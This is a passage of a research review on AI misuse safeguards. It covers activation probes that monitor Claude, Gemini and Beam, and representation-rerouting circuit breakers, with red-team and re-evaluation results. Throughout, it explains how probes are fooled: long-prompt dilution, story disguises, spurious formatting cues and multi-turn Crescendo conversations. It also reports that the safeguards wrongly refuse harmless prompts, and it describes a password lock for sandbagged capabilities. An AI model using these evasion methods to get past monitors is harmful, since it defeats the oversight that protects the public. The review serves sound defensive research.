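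The result has several limitations. The attacks were recordings, so nobody had adjusted them to fool this probe. The researchers cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, which excludes longer exchanges, the hardest case for probes. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe's score crossed the threshold at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although the probe and the classifiers all refused the same share of ordinary conversations.

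The probe is most useful in combination with a classifier. When the researchers averaged the logits of different pairs of detectors, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, so one could often make up for the other's mistakes.

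The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the combinations' results. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this can't explain much of the gain.

### The production system of January 2026

Anthropic's production system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs a probe on every exchange as the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The system then decides on a weighted average of the two logits:

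$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

In the earlier cascade, the second classifier made the final decision alone. Here, a high probe score can outweigh a slightly negative classifier score. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.2, which still points toward "harmful". The classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe scores too low.

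Cunningham and colleagues measured the system's effect on users in December 2025 through a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without interfering. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. Both newer systems without probes had refused slightly less, though on different traffic.

The saving in compute is much clearer. The production system uses about 1/40 as much compute as the single exchange classifier and 1/8 as much as the earlier cascade. The formula for a cascade's average compute gives almost the same ratio between the two cascades. With a first stage that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic going to the second, the average is $0.055\,c_2$, compared with $0.43\,c_2$ for the cascade with a small language model as its first stage. The rough estimate that put the earlier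 cascade at just under 7% of the main model's compute would put this system at less than 1%.

### What one discovery proves

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts against the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. The discovery rate was 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, the lowest of the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. The oldest system's rate was 1.87.

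One event is very little to go on. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none is

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 12\%.$$

This treats the oldest system's rate as exactly known, although it comes from only 13 discoveries. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%. The 95% confidence interval for the production system's true rate runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the oldest system's rate.

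There is even less evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust than the other two exchange-based designs. Those two had seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 attempts combined. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one vulnerability nearly half the time.

The researchers also note that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But a minimum tends to fall as discoveries accumulate, and this system had only one discovery. The average discovery time for the earlier cascade was 33 hours. The number of attempts is also a doubtful measure of effort, since 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours is one every 32 seconds. Many were presumably small variations on the same idea.

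The red-teaming is good evidence that Anthropic cut compute about fortyfold without losing much robustness, but weak evidence that robustness improved.

### How long prompts defeat simple probes

Google also uses probes to guard its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments behind them, which used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes score only the prompt. Such requests are hard to detect because they can look much like a defender's requests or ordinary programming.

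Training on very long prompts takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Many failed, including a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt and missed 99% of the long attacks.

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes a short attack in a long prompt. Suppose each harmless token scores −1 and each token of a 100-token attack scores 5. A 200-token prompt containing the attack averages 2, well into the harmful range. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's −1.

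An attention probe improves on plain averaging by learning how much weight to give each token. But in a long prompt, the ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack. If each token of the attack had 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the attack would have 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but less than 2% in a 900,000-token one. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the long attacks.

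Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token prevents dilution but creates false alarms. If one harmless token in a million had a misleadingly high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. In the experiments, one probe that used this method caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average within every 10-token window and uses the highest one. This can make a short attack stand out while reducing the effect of a single misleading token. Anthropic's smoothing relies on much the same idea.

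The table shows some of the results. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in stories missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
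| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The selected probe did nearly as well without that training. The probe's overall error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

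The probe with the moving average resembles Anthropic's but isn't a fair test of it. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on plain averages, without the weighted loss, and applied the moving average only after training.

They also combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the uncertain cases in between. Sending Flash about 8% of the prompts gave a lower error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error overlap. Anthropic's system, by contrast, always runs the classifier before blocking an exchange that the probe flags.

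### Finding the harmful part of a long session

AI agents make the problem harder, because one session can mix hours of legitimate programming with a few harmful steps. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. They had language models divide more than 50,000 training sessions into over a million passages and label each passage separately. Separate labels address the shared-opening problem more directly than a weighted loss does, because a harmless opening can have its own label.

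Their probe is nonlinear. It reduces the 5,120 activations from one layer to 64 numbers and feeds them into a small recurrent network, which carries a memory of 128 numbers from token to token. The same activations can therefore get different scores depending on the earlier tokens. The probe has only about 350,000 parameters.

A probe trained on labeled passages was much better at identifying the harmful requests in a session than a matching probe trained with one label per session, scoring 0.90 versus 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe trained with one label per session was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 versus 0.947.

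Alfano and colleagues report that their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text from written instructions. They had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, but in the test the probe flagged 10.8% of harmless passages and Kimi K3 flagged 7.2%. For whole sessions, the two were almost equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%, so the probe's main advantage was in locating the harm within a session. The probe also had the benefit of training on labels from the same process that graded it, while Kimi K3 had no special training for the task.

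Locating the harm lets a system block a dangerous step without ending the session. The probe was far from perfect at this. It flagged less than 1% of the passages in entirely harmless sessions, but 21% of the passages labeled harmless in sessions that also contained harmful ones. The researchers checked some of these flagged passages and thought many did contain harmful content that the labels had missed.

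### New kinds of traffic

A probe's accuracy can fall when traffic differs from the examples it was trained on. At one setting, the probe for Beam detected 97.8% of harmful sessions in the researchers' synthetic data and flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. At the same setting, it detected 92.5% of harmful sessions in data from real deployments and flagged 6.9% of the harmless ones. In a set of sessions from the red-teaming company Gray Swan, it flagged about 19% of the harmless ones, though the sample was small.

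Ordinary programming triggered far fewer false alarms. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, and it flagged 0.56%. The language-model monitors flagged at most 0.09%, although they scored each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token. The language models also did better on standalone cybersecurity requests when the false-positive rate had to be low. In the researchers' synthetic sessions, all the monitors became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer, but the probe remained the most accurate.

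This probe improved with more training data, and the improvement showed no clear sign of leveling off at a million passages. Cunningham and colleagues found no benefit from using more than about a quarter of their data. A recurrent network can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, which may be part of the reason, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

Another way to improve generalization is to give the main model written instructions about what to look for and then probe its activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this when there is compute to spare, because such probes need less training data and generalize well. However, processing the instructions takes extra compute, and probes are attractive partly because they need little.

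Even an ordinary probe slows a live system somewhat. When the probe for Beam shared the model's four graphics processors and 64 people used the system at once, throughput fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. The probe's arithmetic takes almost no time, but the system has to hold back each token until its score arrives.

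A company that only wants to record suspicious activity doesn't need to make the model wait for its probes. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that lets some probes stop a request before the next token, while others run separately. If a separate probe falls behind, it normally loses data and the model continues at full speed. Losing data is acceptable for gathering statistics but not for blocking a weapon recipe.

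OpenAI also uses probes, both in its safeguards against misuse and on its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0" of internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer. All these companies run the models they monitor. A business that uses someone else's model through an API usually can't get the activations, so it has to rely on the provider's probe or on a text classifier. The provider has to train a new probe for each new model, because a probe's weights fit only one model's activations.

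### Attacks designed to fool a probe

A probe can learn a cue that has nothing to do with harm. In 2024, Anthropic researchers writing in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* found that academic-paper formatting correlated with harmlessness in their synthetic training data, and they exploited this correlation to attack their activation classifiers. Someone who discovers such a cue can make the probe rate a harmful request as safer without changing the substance of the request.

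Disguising a request as a story also worked well against the Gemini probes. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each harmful request into a story, then used another model to check that the resulting answers were harmful. Their selected probe missed 42% of these prompts, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The probe with the moving average missed only 14%, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

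The researchers call these attacks adaptive, although they rewrote each request only once and didn't adjust it to the probe's response. They had tried a more elaborate method that used feedback, but it didn't work significantly better. They conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The results for Beam look much better. Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from Gray Swan, succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts to attack the model before it had a probe. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attacks with the probe, the rate of successful, undetected attacks fell to 0.56%. But Shade had never received feedback from the probe, so it couldn't search for attacks that would evade it. Even without adapting, it had at least one successful, undetected attack on 16 of 88 harmful tasks, down from 77 before the probe.

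Anthropic's red-teaming is a more demanding test, because people attacked the live production system and could change their approach after each block. But it tested the probe and the classifier together, so we can't infer from the single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts how well the probe would have worked alone. It also concerned weapons information, where the forbidden content is more distinctive than in cybersecurity, so a similar system might not work as well against requests for hacking help.

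## How does representation rerouting interrupt harmful answers, and how well has it lasted?

Unlike a probe, which only reads a model's activations, representation rerouting changes the model so that a harmful answer becomes incoherent as the model writes it. Zou and colleagues, most of whom worked at Gray Swan, introduced the method in June 2024. They use "circuit breakers" for all methods that interrupt harmful generation from inside the model, and rerouting is the one they tested most thoroughly.

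Representation rerouting did extremely well in the tests published with it. Two months later, other researchers reported that experienced testers using only a chat window had got past it on about half of the harmful tasks they tried. Much of the later research tries to explain or close the gap between these results.

### The two training sets

The method needs two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers. Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write them, and removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests they planned to test on. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound alarming.

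Refusal training complicates the first collection. When Llama-3 receives a harmful request, it tends to prepare a refusal, so its activations aren't the ones that produce harmful answers. The researchers therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. This reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

They also added refusals to Llama-3's retain set so that training wouldn't damage the model's existing tendency to refuse. Without those refusals, the attack success rate fell even lower, to 0.6%, but the model became less capable.

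### Turning one vector and preserving another

Training uses the original network, which stays frozen, and a copy with small trainable additions in its first 21 layers. Both process the same text, and training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20.

For harmful text, let $h$ be the original's list of activations and $h'$ the copy's. The rerouting loss is the cosine similarity between them, cut off at zero:

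$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h' \rVert}\right).$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose there were only two activations, and the original vector was (1, 0). Before training, the copy is identical to the original, so the loss is 1. If training moves the copy's vector to (0.8, 0.6), the loss falls to 0.8. At (0, 1), the two vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. Moving further, to (−0.6, 0.8), would make the cosine −0.6, but the cutoff would keep the loss at 0, so training would not push the vector any further. Without the cutoff, training would push it towards (−1, 0), which lies on the same line as the original, and changing the sign would recover the original.

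For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h - h' \rVert_2.$$

If the original model represents a harmless text as (0, 2) and the copy represents it as (0.3, 2.4), the retain loss is 0.5, and training pulls the copy back towards (0, 2). The retain loss depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, whereas the rerouting loss depends only on direction.

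The total loss weights the two parts differently as training proceeds. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r.$$

For Llama-3-8B, $\alpha$ was 10 and $T$ was 150. The weights therefore started at about 10 for rerouting and 0 for retention, passed 7.5 and 2.5 at the halfway point, and ended at 5 each. The early steps mostly disrupt the harmful activations, and the later ones increasingly protect everything else. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The finished model needs no extra computation when people use it, unlike a model guarded by a separate classifier.

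In a real model with 4,096 activations per layer, a vector has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it, and the rerouting loss doesn't specify which one the copy should use. Zou and colleagues also tried a random direction as the target. On Llama-3, one version failed to train, and another let through 9.7% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral-7B, a random target stopped more attacks than the cosine loss did but made the model worse at ordinary conversation.

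### Why the answer falls apart

Training doesn't change the layers after layer 20. They are still suited to the original activations, but they turn whatever they receive into a next word. Suppose one of these layers gives the correct next word a lead over its only rival equal to five times the first activation. With the original vector (1, 0), the lead is 5 and the model picks the correct word 99% of the time. With (0, 1), the lead is 0 and the model picks the correct word only half the time. If it picks the wrong word, that word becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes the next choice even worse.

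The vector also encodes grammar, topic and position in the sentence, and the rerouting loss rotates the whole vector. This is probably why the model often produces gibberish rather than a fluent answer with the dangerous part missing.

Unlike rerouting, refusal training teaches the model to begin its answer with a refusal, but leaves it able to write the harmful answer if something gets it past that beginning. An attacker can do this by supplying the answer's opening words. Rerouting cut that attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 84.9% to 3.3%.

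When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a drug recipe, the copy's activations diverged from the original's while the copy was still processing that opening. When they lightly disguised the drug's name, Mistral-7B's activations did not clearly diverge until it had begun to write. They report that in such cases the text usually becomes meaningless before it reveals anything harmful.

A user who triggers the mechanism by accident gets nonsense without an explanation. The researchers suggest adding a probe that detects when the activations have changed, stops the model and shows a proper message.

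### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested each model with plain harmful requests and with nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. The first two rows of the table show averages across all ten conditions.

| Test | Original model | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Image model, harmful requests without an attack | 77.4% | 2.3% |
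| Image model, pictures optimized to cause compliance | 91.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful function calls, plain request | 58% | 8% |
| Harmful function calls, model forced to begin the call | 82% | 14% |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused, Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmless WildChat requests refused, Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The handwritten jailbreaks in this test came from a collection by Shen and colleagues, which is full of prompts that set up a character. Rerouting cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 77.4% to 6.8% on Mistral-7B and from 8.3% to zero on Llama-3-8B. It therefore stopped nearly all of the classic persona prompts, although these were already old and rarely worked on Llama-3 even without rerouting.

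The most successful attack an ordinary user could carry out used another language model to keep rewriting the request in plain English. It still worked 23.3% of the time on Mistral-7B and 7.5% on Llama-3-8B, an early hint that rerouting is weaker against fluent, persistent persuasion than against odd strings of characters.

The image test used 133 harmful combinations of a picture and a text. An instruction to refuse unsafe requests reduced compliance to 12.0% when there was no attack, but the model still complied 96.2% of the time when shown optimized pictures. The function-calling test contained 100 requests for harmful actions. It matters for AI agents, which act by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. Rerouting slightly improved the model's score on a separate test of ordinary function calls.

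Representation rerouting barely changed general ability. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, went from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. The increase in refusals was also small in absolute terms. Llama-3-8B refused about 31 of 500 harmless requests, up from 11, while Claude 3 Opus refused 103. But the requests came from WildChat, where most people ask about ordinary things, so the test contains few of the borderline requests that an oversensitive safeguard is most likely to refuse wrongly.

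Gray Swan also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. Attacks on Cygnet succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, and the only attack that succeeded at all was one that directly edits the numbers representing the input words.

### A probe trained for the same job

Zou and colleagues also asked whether it was necessary to change the model. They trained "harmfulness probes" on the same two collections of text to score every token of an answer, and replaced the whole answer with a refusal if any token scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the refusal rate on WildChat requests was about the same as the rerouted model's. The table gives average attack success over five settings.

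| Defense | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better overall, but on Mistral-7B the neural-network probe stopped slightly more of the handwritten jailbreaks and of the attacks that edit the input's numerical representation. The comparison favored the probe in one respect, because the attacker didn't know about it and never tried to fool it. The probe was at a disadvantage in another, because it read only one layer and reacted to any single suspicious token. The probes that Cunningham and colleagues built later use all the layers and smooth the scores, so they might have closed some of the gap.

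### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

When Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic, they are making a modest claim about training and a much more ambitious one about protection.

The claim about training is largely true, since a developer using this method has to collect only examples of harmful text, not jailbreaks. Attacks played a small part, because the researchers used recorded ones from HarmBench's validation set to choose settings such as the weights. In adversarial training, by contrast, a developer trains the model on an attack and hopes it will also resist others. An adversarially trained version of Mistral-7B still let through 31.7% of attacks on average, more than three times as many as the rerouted version.

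The claim about protection needs harmful answers to look alike inside the network whatever conversation led to them. It also needs them to resemble the harmful answers in the training set. Zou and colleagues tested the resemblance themselves. They divided their harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3-8B on each, and attacked every version with requests from all six. Each version was most robust in its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities helped elsewhere too, while training on cybercrime helped much less. (Mistral-7B was less sensitive to the choice.)

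With rerouting, developers need to anticipate every harm they want to prevent, but not every attack that could elicit it. This is a good tradeoff for well-known dangers such as nerve agents, because there are far fewer things a model should never explain than ways to ask about them. The tradeoff is poor for dangers nobody has yet thought to include in the training set.

Nine kinds of attack are too few to establish whether different attacks lead to similar activations. Zou and colleagues claimed dramatically better robustness only for single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer.

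### Stronger attacks

In the first serious re-evaluation, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) tested the attack that directly edits the numbers representing the input. They improved its optimization, which raised its success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on the rerouted Mistral-7B and from 9.6% to 51.7% on the rerouted Llama-3-8B. When they also checked 20 answers for each request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

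The last step makes the result look worse than one answer per request would, since repeated tries make at least one success more likely. The attack also needs access to the model's internals, which Schwinn and Geisler consider unrealistic for a proprietary model. It reached 100% on three ordinary models as well, so the weakness isn't unique to rerouting. They argued that nearly all defenses fail against an attack this powerful, and that a claim to have withstood it should arouse suspicion.

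They thank Zou and colleagues, whose work they were criticizing, for publishing the code and trained models and for helping with the evaluation. The original paper had described this kind of attack as unrealistically strong.

The next re-evaluation is harder to dismiss because the attackers had only the access any customer has. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attempt 240 harmful tasks from HarmBench through a chat window. Up to three people tried each task, for up to 30 minutes each. They succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3-8B on 51.7% of the tasks, compared with 8.3% for six automated attacks combined.

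Successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful. Li and colleagues caution against directly comparing humans with programs, because the people had more turns and more freedom. It's unclear how much of the difference came from longer conversations and how much from human ingenuity. Across the four defenses in the study, more than nine in ten successful attacks needed more than one turn.

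Rerouting was the most robust of those four. Two defenses from other groups failed on 75.4% and 87.9% of the tasks, and Cygnet failed on 70.4%. People found Cygnet easier to break than plain rerouting, even though Cygnet had scored much better in Gray Swan's automated tests, where it looked almost perfect.

The red-teamers' comments suggest what triggered the defense. Several thought particular words set off the gibberish, and found they did better when they avoided those words. After one nonsensical answer, they usually had to start a new conversation. One described the model as almost immune to fictional framing, which usually works well as an attack. That is encouraging for a safeguard against personas, though it's one person's impression. Some comments mention virology, the subject of a separate experiment on a different model, so the testers may have mixed up the two.

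More than a year later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses with methods that learn from each failure. Against circuit breakers, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to attack succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench tasks they tried. They checked the successes by hand, so automatic grading errors can't explain the figure.

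Nasr and colleagues blame the failure on training against a fixed set of known attacks. That explanation fits some of the other defenses they studied, but circuit breakers are trained on harmful answers and don't need examples of attacks. The result is still evidence against the stronger reading of "attack-agnostic". Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget and asked only whether each defense could fail, so the result doesn't show how much effort a break takes.

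### How a conversation changes the activations

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined the model's internal representations to find out why multi-turn jailbreaks work. They used Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful one in small steps. An automated version succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the rerouted Llama-3-8B, only slightly less often than against the original.

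They then took five successful conversations and kept the final harmful answer identical while varying how much of the preceding conversation the model could read. A small neural network, which had been right 99.9% of the time on single-turn examples, used the model's activations to classify each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. When the model read only the last question and answer, the classifier usually labeled many of the tokens harmful. Adding one more exchange usually reduced the share of tokens labeled harmful sharply, and that share tended to keep falling as the conversation got longer.

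The same harmful words produced different activations depending on what came before them. After a gradual and friendly conversation, the activations resembled those of harmless text, which the retain loss had trained the model to keep unchanged. This is direct evidence against the idea that a harmful output has the same internal representation whatever produced it.

The model's activations depended on the content of the conversation, and it made almost no difference whether the model appeared to have written the earlier answers itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by pasting the whole conversation into a single user message, which produced nearly the same activations.

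The researchers examined only five conversations, chosen because the jailbreaks had succeeded, so conversations that the circuit breaker stopped might look different. They also found that the automatic grades didn't always match their own judgment of whether a jailbreak had succeeded, so the 54.2% is approximate. But it is close to the 51.7% that Li and colleagues got with human attackers and human reviewers.

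A persona prompt is also context, so in principle it could shift the activations in the same way. Most of the handwritten jailbreaks in the original tests evidently didn't shift them far enough, but a character that develops over many turns might.

### Harmless questions that set it off

The small rise in refusals on WildChat understated how much rerouting can increase refusals of harmless prompts. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, tested Gray Swan's released models on harmless prompts with suspicious wording. On one such collection, WildJailbreak, the original Llama-3-8B answered 92.0% of the prompts and the rerouted version answered 52.4%. The original Mistral-7B answered 100% and its rerouted version answered 82.0%.

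The rerouted Llama did about as well on XSTest as the original, scoring 85.8% against 85.1%, probably because XSTest was in the retain set. The model had learned to keep answering those questions as the original did, but this generalized only partly to similar questions.

Yousefpour and colleagues also trained their own version of Llama-3-8B with the same rerouting method but different data. It answered 89.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, and its average attack success rate was 8.6%, compared with 8.0% for the released model. Most of the excessive caution therefore seems to come from the choice of training examples rather than the loss function. However, the new version's training data included other WildJailbreak prompts, which gave it an advantage.

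*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a more favorable result for circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B. The circuit-breaker version refused 16.5% of harmless test requests, fewer than any of the four alternatives, which refused between 20.0% and 39.5%. On Mistral-7B, circuit breakers refused 27.0%, while the paper's new method refused 8.5%. Over-refusal rates vary so much with the model, the training data and the test that no single rate describes rerouting well.

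### Successors that change the loss

Yousefpour and colleagues developed a method called RepBend, which replaces the cosine with distance. If $v_s$ is the change in the activations for safe text and $v_u$ the change for unsafe text, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert_2 - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert_2 - \beta\, C + \gamma\, D.$$

The first term keeps safe activations where they were, and the second rewards moving unsafe ones as far as possible. In the two-dimensional example, rerouting gives no further reward once (1, 0) has become (0, 1), a distance of 1.4. RepBend gives more reward for moving on to (0, 10), a distance of about 10. $C$ measures how similar the activations for different unsafe prompts are. Rewarding this similarity encourages the model to respond to all unsafe prompts in the same way, ideally with a refusal. $D$ measures how much the model's predictions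 on safe text have changed.

Across eight tests, RepBend's average attack success rate was 3.1% on Llama-3-8B and about 3.2% on Mistral-7B, compared with 8.0% and 11.7% for the released circuit-breaker models. On Llama, however, almost all of the improvement over the retrained circuit breaker came from attacks that need more access than an ordinary chat provides. For attacks through ordinary prompts, the success rate was 3.0% against RepBend and 2.9% against the retrained circuit breaker.

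RepBend doesn't clearly reduce over-refusal. Llama-3-8B answered 89.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts with either RepBend or the retrained circuit breaker, while Mistral-7B answered 93.6% with RepBend and 97.6% with the circuit breaker. On the small model Gemma2 2B, RepBend lowered the share of harmless prompts answered from 98.8% to 82.8%. Models trained with RepBend can still produce gibberish, and further training on harmful text brings the harmful answers back, a weakness that matters mainly for models whose weights anyone can download.

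*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) treats the rerouting and RepBend losses as special cases of a more general one. It points out that neither explicitly separates harmless activations from harmful ones. Both compare the new model with the old one, and a harmless question about poisons can lie so close to a harmful one that moving the harmful activations drags the harmless ones along. The proposed "triplet" loss compares distances. For harmful text, it asks that the new activations be closer to a chosen target than to the original activations, by at least a fixed margin $m$:

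$$\max\big(0,\ d(h', \text{target}) - d(h', h) + m\big).$$

If the new activations are at distance 1 from the target and 4 from the original, and the margin is 2, the loss is 0. If both distances are 3, the loss is 2. A matching term for harmless text keeps its activations away from the harmful region.

### Drawing the boundary explicitly

*X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a successor to representation rerouting can reduce over-refusal. It keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third, which uses pairs of texts. Each pair contains a refusal of a harmful request and a harmless exchange on a sensitive subject, such as a question about what methamphetamine does to the body. The third loss pushes the activations for the two texts towards right angles, so that the harmless exchange is no longer close to the region where the model refuses.

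They also trained every method in the comparison on examples based on multi-turn attacks, which the original circuit breakers were never trained on. The table shows the success rate of ActorAttack, an automated multi-turn attack, and the share of harmless prompts refused, averaged over four collections.

| Model | Defense | Multi-turn attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 58.5% | 9.4% |
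| | Rerouting | 16.5% | 34.8% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 76.0% | 8.2% |
| | Rerouting | 15.5% | 31.1% |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 70.0% | 12.1% |
| | Rerouting | 15.0% | 45.6% |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0% | 19.8% |

X-Boundary removes most of the additional refusals and reduces robustness by at most two percentage points. But all three models still refuse more harmless prompts than before. The collections consist of unusually tricky prompts, so refusal rates would be much lower on ordinary users' prompts.

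The table also shows that rerouting can resist multi-turn attacks if its training set includes them. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of Crescendo, the attack that Microsoft's researchers used, from 34% to 10%. This weakens the conclusion that rerouting inherently works only against single-message attacks, but it also implies that developers still have to anticipate the form of the attack. The training conversations and ActorAttack came from the same earlier study, so their similarity probably explains part of the improvement. The attackers here were also programs, and the experience with Cygnet gives reason not to assume that people would do as badly.

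*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) continues work on the trade-off with another method that edits activations to reduce wrongful refusals. On one of the three small models tested, attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time on average, and the model still refused 21.0% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts.

### Where rerouting is in use

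Researchers still use rerouting as a standard comparison. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tries to preserve a model's refusals during later fine-tuning, includes circuit breakers and RepBend among its baselines.

Some researchers have also used representation rerouting as a lock, so that a model hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests whether the hidden ability can be recovered without the password. Applying a fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the ability from an ordinary lock. When the lock used rerouting, the same technique recovered none, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The rerouting acts again each time the network runs, so it undoes any fixed change made at an earlier layer. The paper doesn't claim that the lock would survive an attack tailored to each input,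 and cites Schwinn and Geisler's result as a reason for caution.

The same study found that multiple-choice tests can make a circuit breaker look weaker than it is. Rerouting corrupts text as the model writes it, so a test that needs only a single letter may not trigger the corruption. A model can pick the right letter and still be unable to write a coherent explanation.

Among the leading developers, xAI (2025) has made the clearest reference to the method. Its draft risk management framework, issued in February 2025, lists circuit breakers among the safeguards that the company "may potentially utilize" for its Grok models, which does not establish that it has used them. The safeguards that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described in detail are classifiers and probes. Gray Swan did offer its Cygnet model to customers, but it is small by those companies' standards.

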